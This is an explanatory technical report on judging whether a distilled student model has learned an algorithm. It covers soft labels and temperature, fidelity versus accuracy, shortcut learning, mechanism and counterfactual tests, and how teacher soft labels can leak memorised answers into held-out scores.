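# Accuracy and mechanism measures for judging whether a distilled model has learned an algorithm

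## What distillation is, and what it means to learn an algorithm

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually a larger model or a group of models with averaged predictions, and the student takes less computing power to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its standard form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Language-model developers now use it to move a large model's capabilities into a small one, combine several specialist models into one, or teach behaviour that at first requires extra context.

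A student model that gives the same answers as its teacher may have learned a procedure that works for any question of that kind, but it may also have memorised answers or be relying on a pattern that happens to hold in the data. The difference matters when someone uses the student on questions unlike those in its training data, and accuracy often doesn't reveal it.

### From raw scores to soft labels

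A model that chooses among fixed answers ends its computation with one raw score, or logit, for each answer. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between the logits, so the probabilities become more even but keep their order. Suppose a teacher receives a picture of a handwritten 2 and has only three possible answers, with logits of 10, 5 and 0.

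| Answer | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.9933 | 0.506 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.307 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.186 |

An ordinary training label for a picture of a 2 records only that it is a 2. The teacher's full set of probabilities, called soft labels, also shows that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. At temperature 1, the probabilities for 3 and 7 are too small to affect training much, but raising the temperature to 10 makes them large enough to matter.

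Training then moves the student's probabilities q towards the teacher's probabilities p, with both models at the same temperature. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities coincide and positive otherwise. Its average over the training examples is the distillation loss. Some descriptions use the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, instead. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set out, the cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's own entropy. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimising one minimises the other.

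A student might have logits of 10 for "2", 0 for "3" and 5 for "7". It gives the right answer with exactly the teacher's confidence, but ranks the two wrong answers in the opposite order. The KL divergence is 0.033 at temperature 1 and 0.060 at temperature 10. The gradients, which training uses to adjust the student, shrink roughly as 1/T² as the temperature T rises, so Hinton and colleagues multiply this loss by T² when they add it to an ordinary loss on the correct labels. With that factor, the student's mistake adds about 6.0 to the loss at temperature 10, about 180 times as much as at temperature 1. After training, the student is returned to temperature 1.

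A higher temperature T is not always better. As T grows, distillation approaches plain logit matching, which minimises half the squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits once each set has a mean of zero. Very low logits then count as much as any others, although the teacher's training hardly constrained them and they may be mostly noise. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with 300 or more units in each of two hidden layers. A student with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4.

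The same experiments indicate how much a student can learn from soft labels. A network with 800 units per layer made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also learned to match a teacher. The teacher made 67. Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from a student's training examples. That student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they raised its bias towards the answer "3". They chose the size of the increase to give the best test score, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Even so, the student could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits.

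In a language model, the "answers" are tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and the teacher provides probabilities for the next token at each position in a text. If developers have only the teacher's text, they can train the student to predict that text without soft labels. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own text and the teacher provides guidance on it, so the student also gets corrections after mistakes that the teacher would not have made.

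### Functions and algorithms

Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as a "mapping from input vectors to output vectors". Such a mapping is a function, which specifies only which answer goes with which input. An algorithm is a way of computing a function. In this report, the word means a procedure with named intermediate quantities, each computed from earlier ones, that gives the right answer for every input the task allows.

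Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until it can't subtract any more, then swaps the two and starts over. The other replaces the repeated subtraction with a single step that takes the remainder. Given 48 and 18, the subtracting version passes through 30 on its way to 12, while the remainder version goes straight to 12. Both return 6, so telling which one ran requires checking whether 30 appeared in the intermediate steps.

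Repeated subtraction is one way of finding a remainder, so any program that carries out the subtracting version also carries out the remainder version, but Seiller points out that the reverse does not hold. Whether two programs use the same algorithm therefore depends on how finely one describes the steps. To judge whether a student has learned an algorithm, a researcher first has to write down the steps at a stated level of detail.

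Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, apply this distinction to neural networks. A network can be described at one extreme by its function from inputs to outputs, and at the other by all its weights and activations, which nobody can read. What the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level lies between the two. Geiger and colleagues ask when a simple, readable algorithm faithfully describes the weights and activations, and they want an answer strict enough to rule out "just-so" stories about what a network does.

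### Three students with the same score

Three students that work differently can each score 100% on a test of two-digit sums that all appeared in training and require no carrying. The first is a lookup table that stores every sum from its training. The second uses a shortcut, adding the units and the tens but ignoring any carry. The third uses the school algorithm, whose intermediate quantities are the sum of the units, the carry, and the sum of the tens with the carry.

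| Sum | Lookup table | Shortcut | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 (on the test and in training) | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 31 + 46 (new, no carrying) | no stored answer | 77 | 77 |
| 27 + 45 (new, with carrying) | no stored answer | 62 | 72 |

New questions of the usual kind expose the lookup table but not the shortcut, which fails only on a kind of question that the test left out. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, appear in the other two corners. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels or position therefore all fit the data. The network learned position, and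 its performance fell to chance when the shapes moved.

Real datasets have the same flaw. The fake-news corpus examined in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) contains no publisher with both true and false articles, so a rule based on an article's truth and a rule based on its publisher's style make the same errors on it. Soft labels don't fix this if the teacher learned from the same data, because a teacher that relies on style will produce soft labels based on style.

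### Four claims about a student

A study that reports a successful distillation might be making any of these claims:

1. The student scores as well as the teacher.
2. The student computes the same function as the teacher.
3. The student uses some algorithm for the task.
4. The student uses the teacher's algorithm.

Two models can have the same accuracy and still compute different functions. Each can answer 90 questions out of 100 correctly but miss a different ten, so that they agree on only 80. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the student's outputs match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. Experiments in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) produced students whose predictions differed considerably from their teachers', even where the student had the capacity to match them perfectly. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge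 Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compares students with control models and describes distillation as a regulariser (an influence on training that curbs overfitting) whose effect depends on the data, rather than a dependable way to transfer the teacher's function.

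A model can also compute a function exactly without having learned an algorithm for it. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a table of all 8,100 sums adds them without errors or intermediate steps. Even two networks that both compute step by step can produce the same function through different mechanisms. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed such a pair in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. In one network the input reaches the output through every other unit, and in the other it travels along a single chain, yet at a chosen delay the two have identical input-output behaviour. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot distinguish the networks, however many are run, but recording from one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

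He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the running answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These differences in size are limited evidence of different algorithms, because two networks could spread the same quantity over different numbers of units and still follow the same steps.

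A student can also learn a correct algorithm that differs from its teacher's. For example, the teacher might add 27 and 45 by columns, carrying a 1, while the student adds 40 to 27 to get 67 and then adds 5 to get 72. Both methods work for every pair of numbers, but they compute different intermediate values, such as the teacher's carry and the student's 67. Trained networks differ in a similar way on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

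The distillation loss depends only on p and q, so two students with the same outputs have the same loss even if they compute those outputs differently. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, note that in standard distillation the student learns from outputs alone and has to find its own way of doing the task. They add a second term to the loss that rewards similarity between chosen parts of the student and corresponding parts of the teacher. Without such a term, a student may still learn a method close to its teacher's, but the loss does not require it. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, found that distilled language models had reorganised some of their teachers' components, merged some and dropped others.

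### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and claims about their algorithms refer to a few standard parts, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. For each token in its input, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each of the model's layers adds to it in turn. A layer's attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the numbers at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original input and everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, so researchers can study one component's contribution at a time. A circuit is a subset of these components that researchers propose as the part that performs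 a task. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, and a difference of x makes the correct answer eˣ times as likely as the wrong one. For the teacher with logits of 10 for "2" and 5 for "3", "2" is about 148 times as likely as "3".

### A teacher with no algorithm to pass on

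The claim that a student uses its teacher's algorithm assumes that the teacher has one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on four language models with short problems such as 226 − 68. They found a circuit for arithmetic and replaced the activity of everything outside it with averages. By their measure, the circuit alone accounted for 96% of the full model's performance. In the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

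Most of these neurons implement crude rules of thumb. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to other patterns in the operands or the result. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest logit because many neurons each raise it slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor simply recall memorised sums. They classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics. Their criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron qualified if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those that the heuristic predicted. The causal evidence for the circuit does not depend on that classification.

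Training a model on arithmetic does not necessarily teach it an algorithm for addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity off a model's internal activity, could recover the last digit of each number in the problem but hardly ever the last digit of their sum. This is unexpected if the model has learned to add. However, a linear probe finds only what the model stores in a simple form, so the sum may be present in another form.

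If a teacher adds using heuristics that sometimes fail, a student with perfect fidelity would copy its mistakes too. A student that did learn to add, perhaps because it was trained on correct labels as well as the teacher's soft labels, would disagree with the teacher wherever the heuristics fail, so learning the task better would lower its fidelity.

### Three kinds of measurement

Test accuracy is the share of test questions that the student answers correctly. Measures of representational similarity, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the student's internal activity with the teacher's on the same inputs. Interventions change the student's internal activity, for instance by replacing some of it with activity from a run on a different input, to test whether the output changes as it would if the student were using a proposed algorithm.

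## Why a high test score does not show that an algorithm was learned

Four premises support the claim that a high test score does not show that a model has learned an algorithm. Some are logically true of any test, and the others depend on evidence about datasets and trained models.

| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| A finite test fixes a model's answers only to the questions on it | Logical |
| On many tests, some shortcut gives the same answers as the algorithm | Empirical |
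| Training often produces models that use such a shortcut | Empirical |
| A model that gives the algorithm's answer to every possible question may still compute it in another way | Logical |

A model that answers 1,000 of the 8,100 two-digit sums correctly could give any answers at all to the other 7,100.

If a model answers n questions drawn at random from some source without a mistake, then with 95% confidence its error rate on that source is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 questions. But this bound applies to the average over the source, and a shortcut may fail only on questions that are rare there. Suppose only one sum in 2,000 requires carrying. A model that ignores carries then has an error rate of 0.05% and a 22% chance of a perfect score on 3,000 random questions. If someone later uses it where half the sums require carrying, it will get half of them wrong.

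A high score can still be evidence for an algorithm without proving it. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely a shortcut was to produce the same score:

odds of algorithm against shortcut after the test = odds before the test × P(score | algorithm) / P(score | shortcut)

In the example, a model that uses the algorithm is certain to get a perfect score, and a model that uses the shortcut has a 22% chance of one. A perfect score therefore multiplies the odds that the model uses the algorithm by about 4.5. If the source contains no sums with carrying, both models are certain to get a perfect score, so getting one doesn't change the odds, however many questions the test has.

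The same problem arises when a study compares a student's score with its teacher's. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) uses the term "retention assumption" for the inference that a student that scores about as well as its teacher on the main test also roughly matches it on some other ability that matters in use, such as knowing when not to answer. The inference is invalid because the main test does not measure that other ability. A distilled student's score also needs careful interpretation, since a teacher's soft labels can leak answers to held-out questions that the teacher trained on.

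### Shortcut learning

Evidence that learners find shortcuts is older than deep learning. Geirhos and colleagues recount an unpublished experiment in which rats navigated a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling apart slightly different colours, despite their poor colour vision, but the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

Neural networks do similar things. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scans, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Other image classifiers recognise cows on grass but not on a beach.

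Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a model might learn into nested groups. Some rules fit the training data. Fewer also work on new examples from the same source, usually a randomly chosen part of the same dataset. Fewer still keep working when the data changes in ways that should not affect the answer. Only this last requirement excludes shortcuts, so an ordinary held-out test does not detect them.

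Whether training produces a shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. The network that told stars from moons by their position was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, would not have learned that shortcut. Shortcut learning is common, but we can't assume that a particular student has done it.

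Language datasets also contain cues that make shortcuts possible. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) cites an earlier study of a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier given only the second sentence reached 67% accuracy, although there are three possible answers and the task makes no sense without the first sentence.

### Two models that write database queries

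Habibi and colleagues then built their own example to show that accuracy can hide a shortcut that a test of the model's mechanism would reveal. Neither of their two models was distilled, since both learned from correct answers rather than from a teacher. The models had the same architecture and training settings, and differed only in the information available during training.

The task was to turn an English request into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The examples came from a synthetic dataset that *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) introduced for research on model internals. Each example includes a schema, which lists the names of a table and its columns, and a request that uses synonyms for those names. For example, the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" comes with a schema that has a table called "backup" with a column called "website", so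 the correct query is SELECT website FROM backup. The intended algorithm is to look up the names in the schema.

Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a 33-million-parameter language model pretrained only on short stories. They included the schema in every training example for one copy and in none for the other.

| Schema in training | Schema in the test | Exact match | Field-name accuracy |
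|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

Field-name accuracy is the share of table and column names that the model gets right, while an exact match requires the whole query to be right. The model that never saw a schema still got 93.5% of the names right, probably because it had learned which database name usually goes with each synonym, such as "website" with "url". This shortcut works on the test because the test has the same regularities as the training data.

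The mechanism test used 100 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differed only in one word of the schema, which was correct in one and wrong in the other. For each prompt, Habibi and colleagues measured the logit difference between the correct word and the wrong one. They then subtracted the value for the altered prompt from the value for the correct prompt. The result, Δ, shows how far the word in the schema shifts the model's preference. A model passed on a pair if it met three conditions:

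1. The size of Δ was at least 0.4.
2. Activation patching at a single layer restored at least 90% of Δ. This meant copying the activity at the schema word's position from the run on the correct prompt into the run on the altered one.
3. The layer that most often restored Δ across all the pairs also did so for this pair.

The model trained with schemas passed the mechanism test on 76 pairs and the model trained without them on 59, a gap of 17 percentage points. Because field-name accuracy differed by only about 5 points, Habibi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism test separates the models better, but their exact-match scores contradict this. Exact match differed by 21.9 points when each model was tested in the way it was trained. When every prompt included a schema, as in the mechanism test, the exact-match scores were 94.0% and 10.4%.

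When the schema was removed, the exact-match score of the model trained with schemas fell from 94.0% to 0.0%, so that model must have been using the schema. The other model did much better without one. These comparisons need only inputs and outputs, and they distinguish the two models far more clearly than the pass rates do.

Another problem for the mechanism test is that a model with no experience of schemas passed it 59% of the time. The test's conditions are lenient. A Δ of 0.4 means the schema word changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 1.5, which could happen if the model merely favours words that appear in its prompt. The patching condition adds little because the two prompts differ by only one word, so restoring the activity at that word's position in an early layer is almost the same as putting the correct word back. Early layers (0 to 2) accounted for 89% of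 the passes by the model trained with schemas.

The paper's text and results table give the same effect size for synonyms but different ones for unrelated words and for the overall effect. These effect sizes are differences between the two models' average Δ, in logits.

| Wrong word in the schema | Effect in the prose | Effect in the table | Passes out of 20, trained with schemas | Passes out of 20, trained without |
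|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, both words used as column names in training ("price"/"cost") | +0.53 | +0.53 | 11 | 5 |
| Synonym, neither word used as a column name ("mouse"/"rat") | +0.57 | +0.57 | 16 | 9 |
| Unrelated, both used as column names ("price"/"brand") | not given | +0.51 | 15 | 14 |
| Unrelated, neither used ("mouse"/"car") | +1.61 | +2.28 | 19 | 17 |
| Unrelated, one used ("price"/"rat") | +2.35 | +0.77 | 15 | 14 |
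| Overall | +1.23 | +0.93 | 76 of 100 | 59 of 100 |

The table's overall figure is the average of its five rows. For the overall figure in the prose to be an average too, the missing effect would have to be +1.09, about twice the table's value. In both versions, the model trained with schemas responds more strongly to the schema, so the direction of the result is clear even though its size is uncertain.

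The pass rates follow a different pattern from the effects. Synonyms account for 13 of the 17 extra passes, while the two models differ by only one or two prompts out of 20 on unrelated words. With 100 prompts per model, a rough 95% interval for the 17-point gap runs from 4 to 30 points. Habibi and colleagues report that other thresholds gave gaps of 10 to 20 points.

They acknowledge that the thresholds need calibrating on models whose mechanisms are already known, and that patching may push a model into unnatural states. They propose that benchmarks require "mechanism certification" alongside accuracy, but only for tasks with a clear intended algorithm. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpreting a model could be a better form of evaluation than scores, provided that researchers can trust the interpretation.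 They cannot yet trust a certificate that 59% of cases receive without the intended training. The experiment shows that a score which gives credit for partly correct answers can hide a shortcut, but not that tests of behaviour in general would miss it.

### Comparing outputs question by question

The database models therefore support the main reply to the argument, that researchers can find shortcuts by making behavioural tests harder, without looking inside the model. With a distilled student, they can compare its output with the teacher's on every question. Fidelity is usually measured by top-1 agreement, the share of questions on which the teacher and student give the same most likely answer, or by the average KL divergence between their probabilities, which also accounts for the less likely answers.

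Agreement depends partly on accuracy. If the teacher's accuracy is a and the student's is b, they must agree on at least a + b − 1 of the questions, and can agree on at most 1 − |a − b|. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* gives the example of three models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The best model agrees with the middle one on at least 70% of questions and with the worst on at most 60%, although none of them learned from another. To correct for this, the study measured how well a teacher agreed with control students that had learned from a different teacher.

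In its main experiments, students learned to classify small photographs into 100 classes from the averaged predictions of five networks. The best training method produced 86% agreement with the teacher on test images, and the control students often agreed with the teacher nearly as much. When the teacher was a single network of the same design as the student, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree on some images. Adding synthetic images to the distillation data raised their agreement but lowered the student's accuracy.

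Much of the problem was in the training process. A smaller student with the same architecture as its teacher matched the teacher's predictions on only 79% of the student's training examples after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. When training started from a blend of 37.5% of the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random ones, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

Later work found a closer link between fidelity and performance in some settings. On small datasets, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its accuracy gain from distillation, although agreement never reached 100%. But some of that gain may not come from the teacher's knowledge. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* reports that control students whose "teacher" gave every class equal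 probability for every input often had the largest accuracy gains.

The same study measured agreement separately on questions the teacher got right and wrong. Where distillation made students agree with their teachers more than the controls did, the increase was often larger on the teacher's mistakes. This may be partly because control models already agree with the teacher on most of its correct answers, leaving little room for an increase. Shared mistakes are still better evidence of how a student works than shared correct answers. Any correct method of adding gives 72 for 27 + 45, but a teacher and student that both answer 62 may both be ignoring the carry.

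For language models, researchers can also compare the student's written reasoning with the teacher's. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* does this with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and finds that students can perform well without reproducing their teacher's steps. BLEU is a crude measure here because the same steps in different words get a low score. Even a perfect match would show only that the texts are the same, and the text may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

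Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, applied several fidelity checks to distilled models that analyse computer programs. The models either detected clones, meaning pairs of code fragments that do the same thing, or predicted whether a function has a security vulnerability. The framework, MetaCompress, gives the teacher and student the same unmodified inputs, then compares their labels, probabilities, confidence and calibration (how well confidence tracks accuracy). In most cases the students' accuracy was within 3 percentage points of their teachers'. The table shows results for students distilled from GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, using a method called AVATAR. The range of possible disagreement follows from the teacher's and student's accuracies.

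| | Clone detection | Vulnerability prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 96.5% | 60.8% |
| Student's accuracy | 93.6% | 59.3% |
| Possible disagreement | 2.9% to 9.9% | 1.5% to 79.9% |
| Observed disagreement | 7% | 36% |

Accuracy alone nearly determines how much the teacher and student can disagree on clone detection, but barely limits it on vulnerability prediction. Two models with the same vulnerability-prediction accuracies and independent mistakes would disagree on about 48% of the functions. The student and teacher disagree on 36%, so the student shares only part of the teacher's behaviour.

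Awal and colleagues also report violations of up to 62% under a stricter check. Where the teacher was at least 90% confident, the student had to give the same label with at least 90% confidence. A student that chose the same label with 60% confidence would fail, so the figure does not measure how often the two models gave different labels.

### Changing the input and predicting the response

A shortcut and an algorithm that agree on ordinary inputs may respond differently when one feature of an input changes. For example, changing 27 + 45 to 27 + 42 removes the need to carry. The correct answer falls from 72 to 69, but the answer of a model that ignores carries rises from 62 to 69. This is called a counterfactual test because it shows what the model would have answered if one feature of the input had been different.

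In a separate experiment, Awal and colleagues renamed variables in programs. Renaming does not change what a program does, so an algorithm for detecting clones would give the same answer. They used automated searches to find names that changed a model's answer on examples it had classified correctly. One search method succeeded on 16.9% of examples for a CodeBERT teacher and 48.6% for its AVATAR student. The student's rate is 2.9 times the teacher's, or about 188% higher, although the abstract describes the drop in performance as up to 285% greater. With another search method, however, a GraphCodeBERT teacher changed its answer on 55.8% of examples and one of its students on only 43.6%.

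*Metamorphic Based Many Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code related Tasks* (2025) reports a similar weakness in distilled models, which were four times less robust than their teachers to changes such as replacing parameter names with synonyms. These results are evidence against both the students and the teachers having learned an algorithm for the task, because a model whose answer changes when a variable is renamed is relying on names.

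Other counterfactual tests have found that students do pick up some of their teachers' characteristic responses. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues trained a teacher to give a photograph the same label when its colours changed. Although the student never saw the altered colours during training, its label stayed the same on 82.1% of test images, compared with 71.3% for a model trained without a teacher and 92.5% for the teacher. Distillation therefore closed about half the gap. The effect was much smaller when the teacher had not learned to ignore colour, so the improvement was not just a general effect of distillation. It was also smaller when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network. Training a student to match outputs on ordinary images can transfer some of the teacher's behaviour on unusual ones, but researchers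 cannot assume that it will.

Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, use counterfactual tests to define what it means for knowledge to pass from teacher to student. They describe each input x as the product of hidden factors z, such as an object's shape and its background, so that x = g(z). A model f uses a set I of these factors on an example if

f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) for every z′ that has the same values as z for the factors in I.

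A set of factors determines a model's output if changing any other factor does not change the output. The set of all factors always meets this condition, so only the smallest such set is informative. Knowledge has transferred if the teacher and student give the same outputs when researchers change the factors systematically.

To control the factors, Wu and colleagues made images with three clues to the correct class: a photograph, a picture of an item of clothing, and the position of a box of random pixels. They trained teachers and students on every combination of one or more clues and tested them on every combination, which gave 343 results for each of three training methods:

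- Ordinary distillation matches the teacher's output probabilities.
- Jacobian matching also matches how much each output changes when each pixel changes slightly.
- Contrastive training makes the student's late-layer activity on an image easy to pair with the teacher's activity on the same image.

With ordinary distillation, when both the teacher's and the student's data contained the box, the student learned to use the box and largely ignored the photograph. Students could also learn a clue that their teacher had never used. If the teacher relied on the box, and the clothing in the student's training data always matched the box's position, the student could learn to classify by the clothing. A test in which the clothing still matched the box's position would not reveal this, because the student would reproduce the teacher's labels.

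Jacobian matching had the subtle effect of making students less likely to learn clues that appeared only in their own data. It helped most where the teacher's data had fewer misleading clues than the student's. Contrastive training brought students' outputs closest to their teachers' and reduced reliance on the box, especially when only one of the two had trained with it. It also lowered accuracy by around 40%, though Wu and colleagues suggest that longer training might recover this.

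A second dataset used strings of binary digits. Under the hard rule, some digits in the string selected others, and the answer was whether the selected digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The dataset could be built so that an easier clue, based on a few separate digits, gave the same answer in some or all examples. Students of a teacher that used the hard rule learned it too, unless the clue was correct in every training example. The more examples the clue worked on, the longer the students took to learn the rule. Jacobian matching sped up learning as long as the clue gave the wrong answer in some examples.

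Wu and colleagues warn that these effects depend on the dataset and the type of input. Their definition also deliberately leaves out how a model is implemented. It identifies which input features affect the answer, so two students that respond to the same features in the same way count as equivalent, even if one uses a lookup table and the other an algorithm.

Counterfactual changes can also be part of training. In *MCD*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) work with models that answer questions about images after seeing a few worked examples. They find the parts of the prompt that support the teacher's answer, then train the student to respond as the teacher does, both when those parts are kept and when they are replaced. Across seven benchmarks, these students scored an average of 4.68 points higher than students trained with ordinary distillation, but this is only indirect evidence that they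 use the examples as their teachers do.

### Longer inputs and exhaustive testing

Longer inputs are a good test for memorisation because the number of possible questions grows quickly with length. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can store only 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. If it correctly adds ten-digit numbers chosen at random, it must be using some of the structure of addition, because it cannot be looking up each sum in a table. It might still be combining many partial rules that fail in rare cases.

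Failure on longer inputs is harder to interpret. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and may have learned to handle only the text positions that occurred in its training data, so it might carry correctly when adding ten-digit numbers but fail with twenty-digit ones. Whether such a model has learned an algorithm depends on whether the researcher claimed it could add numbers of any length or only those of up to ten digits.

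When the domain is small, researchers can test all of it. A student that correctly answers all 8,100 two-digit sums is not using a shortcut, because a shortcut by definition fails somewhere in the domain. That is enough for someone who only needs correct two-digit sums. But a lookup table would also pass, and a table of 8,100 answers is too small to rule out by its size. Researchers cannot test every possible input for language tasks, so they can rule out only the shortcuts they have thought to test for.

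A student model's mistakes can be evidence of the procedure it uses, but a student that makes no mistakes gives us no such evidence. Even if we rule out a lookup table, it could be using any of several correct algorithms.

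## How a teacher's soft labels can inflate a student's held-out score

Researchers usually guard against memorisation by testing a model on examples it did not train on. This precaution can fail for a distilled student if the teacher trained on the test examples. The teacher may have memorised their answers, and its soft labels on other examples can carry enough information for the student to reproduce those answers. The student can then score well on the test examples even though neither model has learned a rule for answering them.

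Two scores help detect this inflation. Held-out accuracy covers examples that the student did not train on, even if the teacher did, while clean accuracy covers only examples that neither model trained on. A study that takes the student's test set from the teacher's training data measures only held-out accuracy. A study whose teacher is a language model with undisclosed training data may also measure only held-out accuracy.

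### Memorised random labels

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) isolated the effect by using labels with no pattern to learn. They scattered points on a plane, gave each point one of three labels at random, and trained a small teacher network until it had memorised them all. Students then trained on 60% of the points and were tested on the other 40%. Students trained on the random labels alone got about 30% of the held-out points right, roughly chance, while those trained on the teacher's soft labels got about 50%. In a second example with 20 labels, the scores were about 6% and 66%.

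The training points' labels contain no information about the other points' labels, so the improvement must have come from the teacher. No student could do better than chance on new points with new random labels.

The effect also occurs in GPT-2, an early language model, which Behrens and Zdeborová fine-tuned to memorise 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random labels. Students trained on soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences got 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the remaining ones right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. An earlier workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025), found similar leakage when students learned from similarities between the teacher's internal representations instead of its outputs.

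### Recovering the answers of a linear teacher

A teacher stores all its memorised answers in one set of weights. The weights that produce the right answer to one example also affect the teacher's outputs on the others, so those outputs contain information about the first answer. For a linear model, we can work out exactly when this information is enough to recover that answer.

Suppose that each input x is a list of d numbers and that the teacher has d weights w. It computes a single logit,

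z = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

and answers "red" if z is positive and "blue" if z is negative. A soft label reveals the logit, because log(p_red / p_blue) = z/T, where T is the temperature. Each logit gives the student one linear equation in d unknown weights. With d examples whose inputs are linearly independent, the student has d equations, and only the teacher's weights satisfy all of them. A student with those weights gives the teacher's answer to every possible input, including every answer that the teacher memorised.

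For example, a teacher with weights (2, −1) has memorised random labels for three inputs, A, B and C. The student trains on A and B, and C is held out.

| Example | Input | Random label | Teacher's logit | Logit with weights (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | red | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | blue | −1 | −3 |
| C (held out) | (3, 5) | red | 1 | −1 |

The logits for A and B give the student two equations, w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 3w₂ = −1. Their only solution is (2, −1), which gives the right answer for C. A student that has only the labels "red" and "blue" might instead settle on the weights (3, −2), which fit A and B equally well but give the wrong answer for C.

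This kind of recovery is possible only within certain limits. If the teacher trained on n examples and the student trains on a fraction ρ of them, the student needs ρn ≥ d, or n/d ≥ 1/ρ. The teacher must also have been able to memorise all n labels. By a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, a large linear model can fit random labels on up to about 2d random inputs. The student can therefore recover every memorised answer when

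1/ρ ≤ n/d ≤ 2,

which requires it to train on at least half of the teacher's examples.

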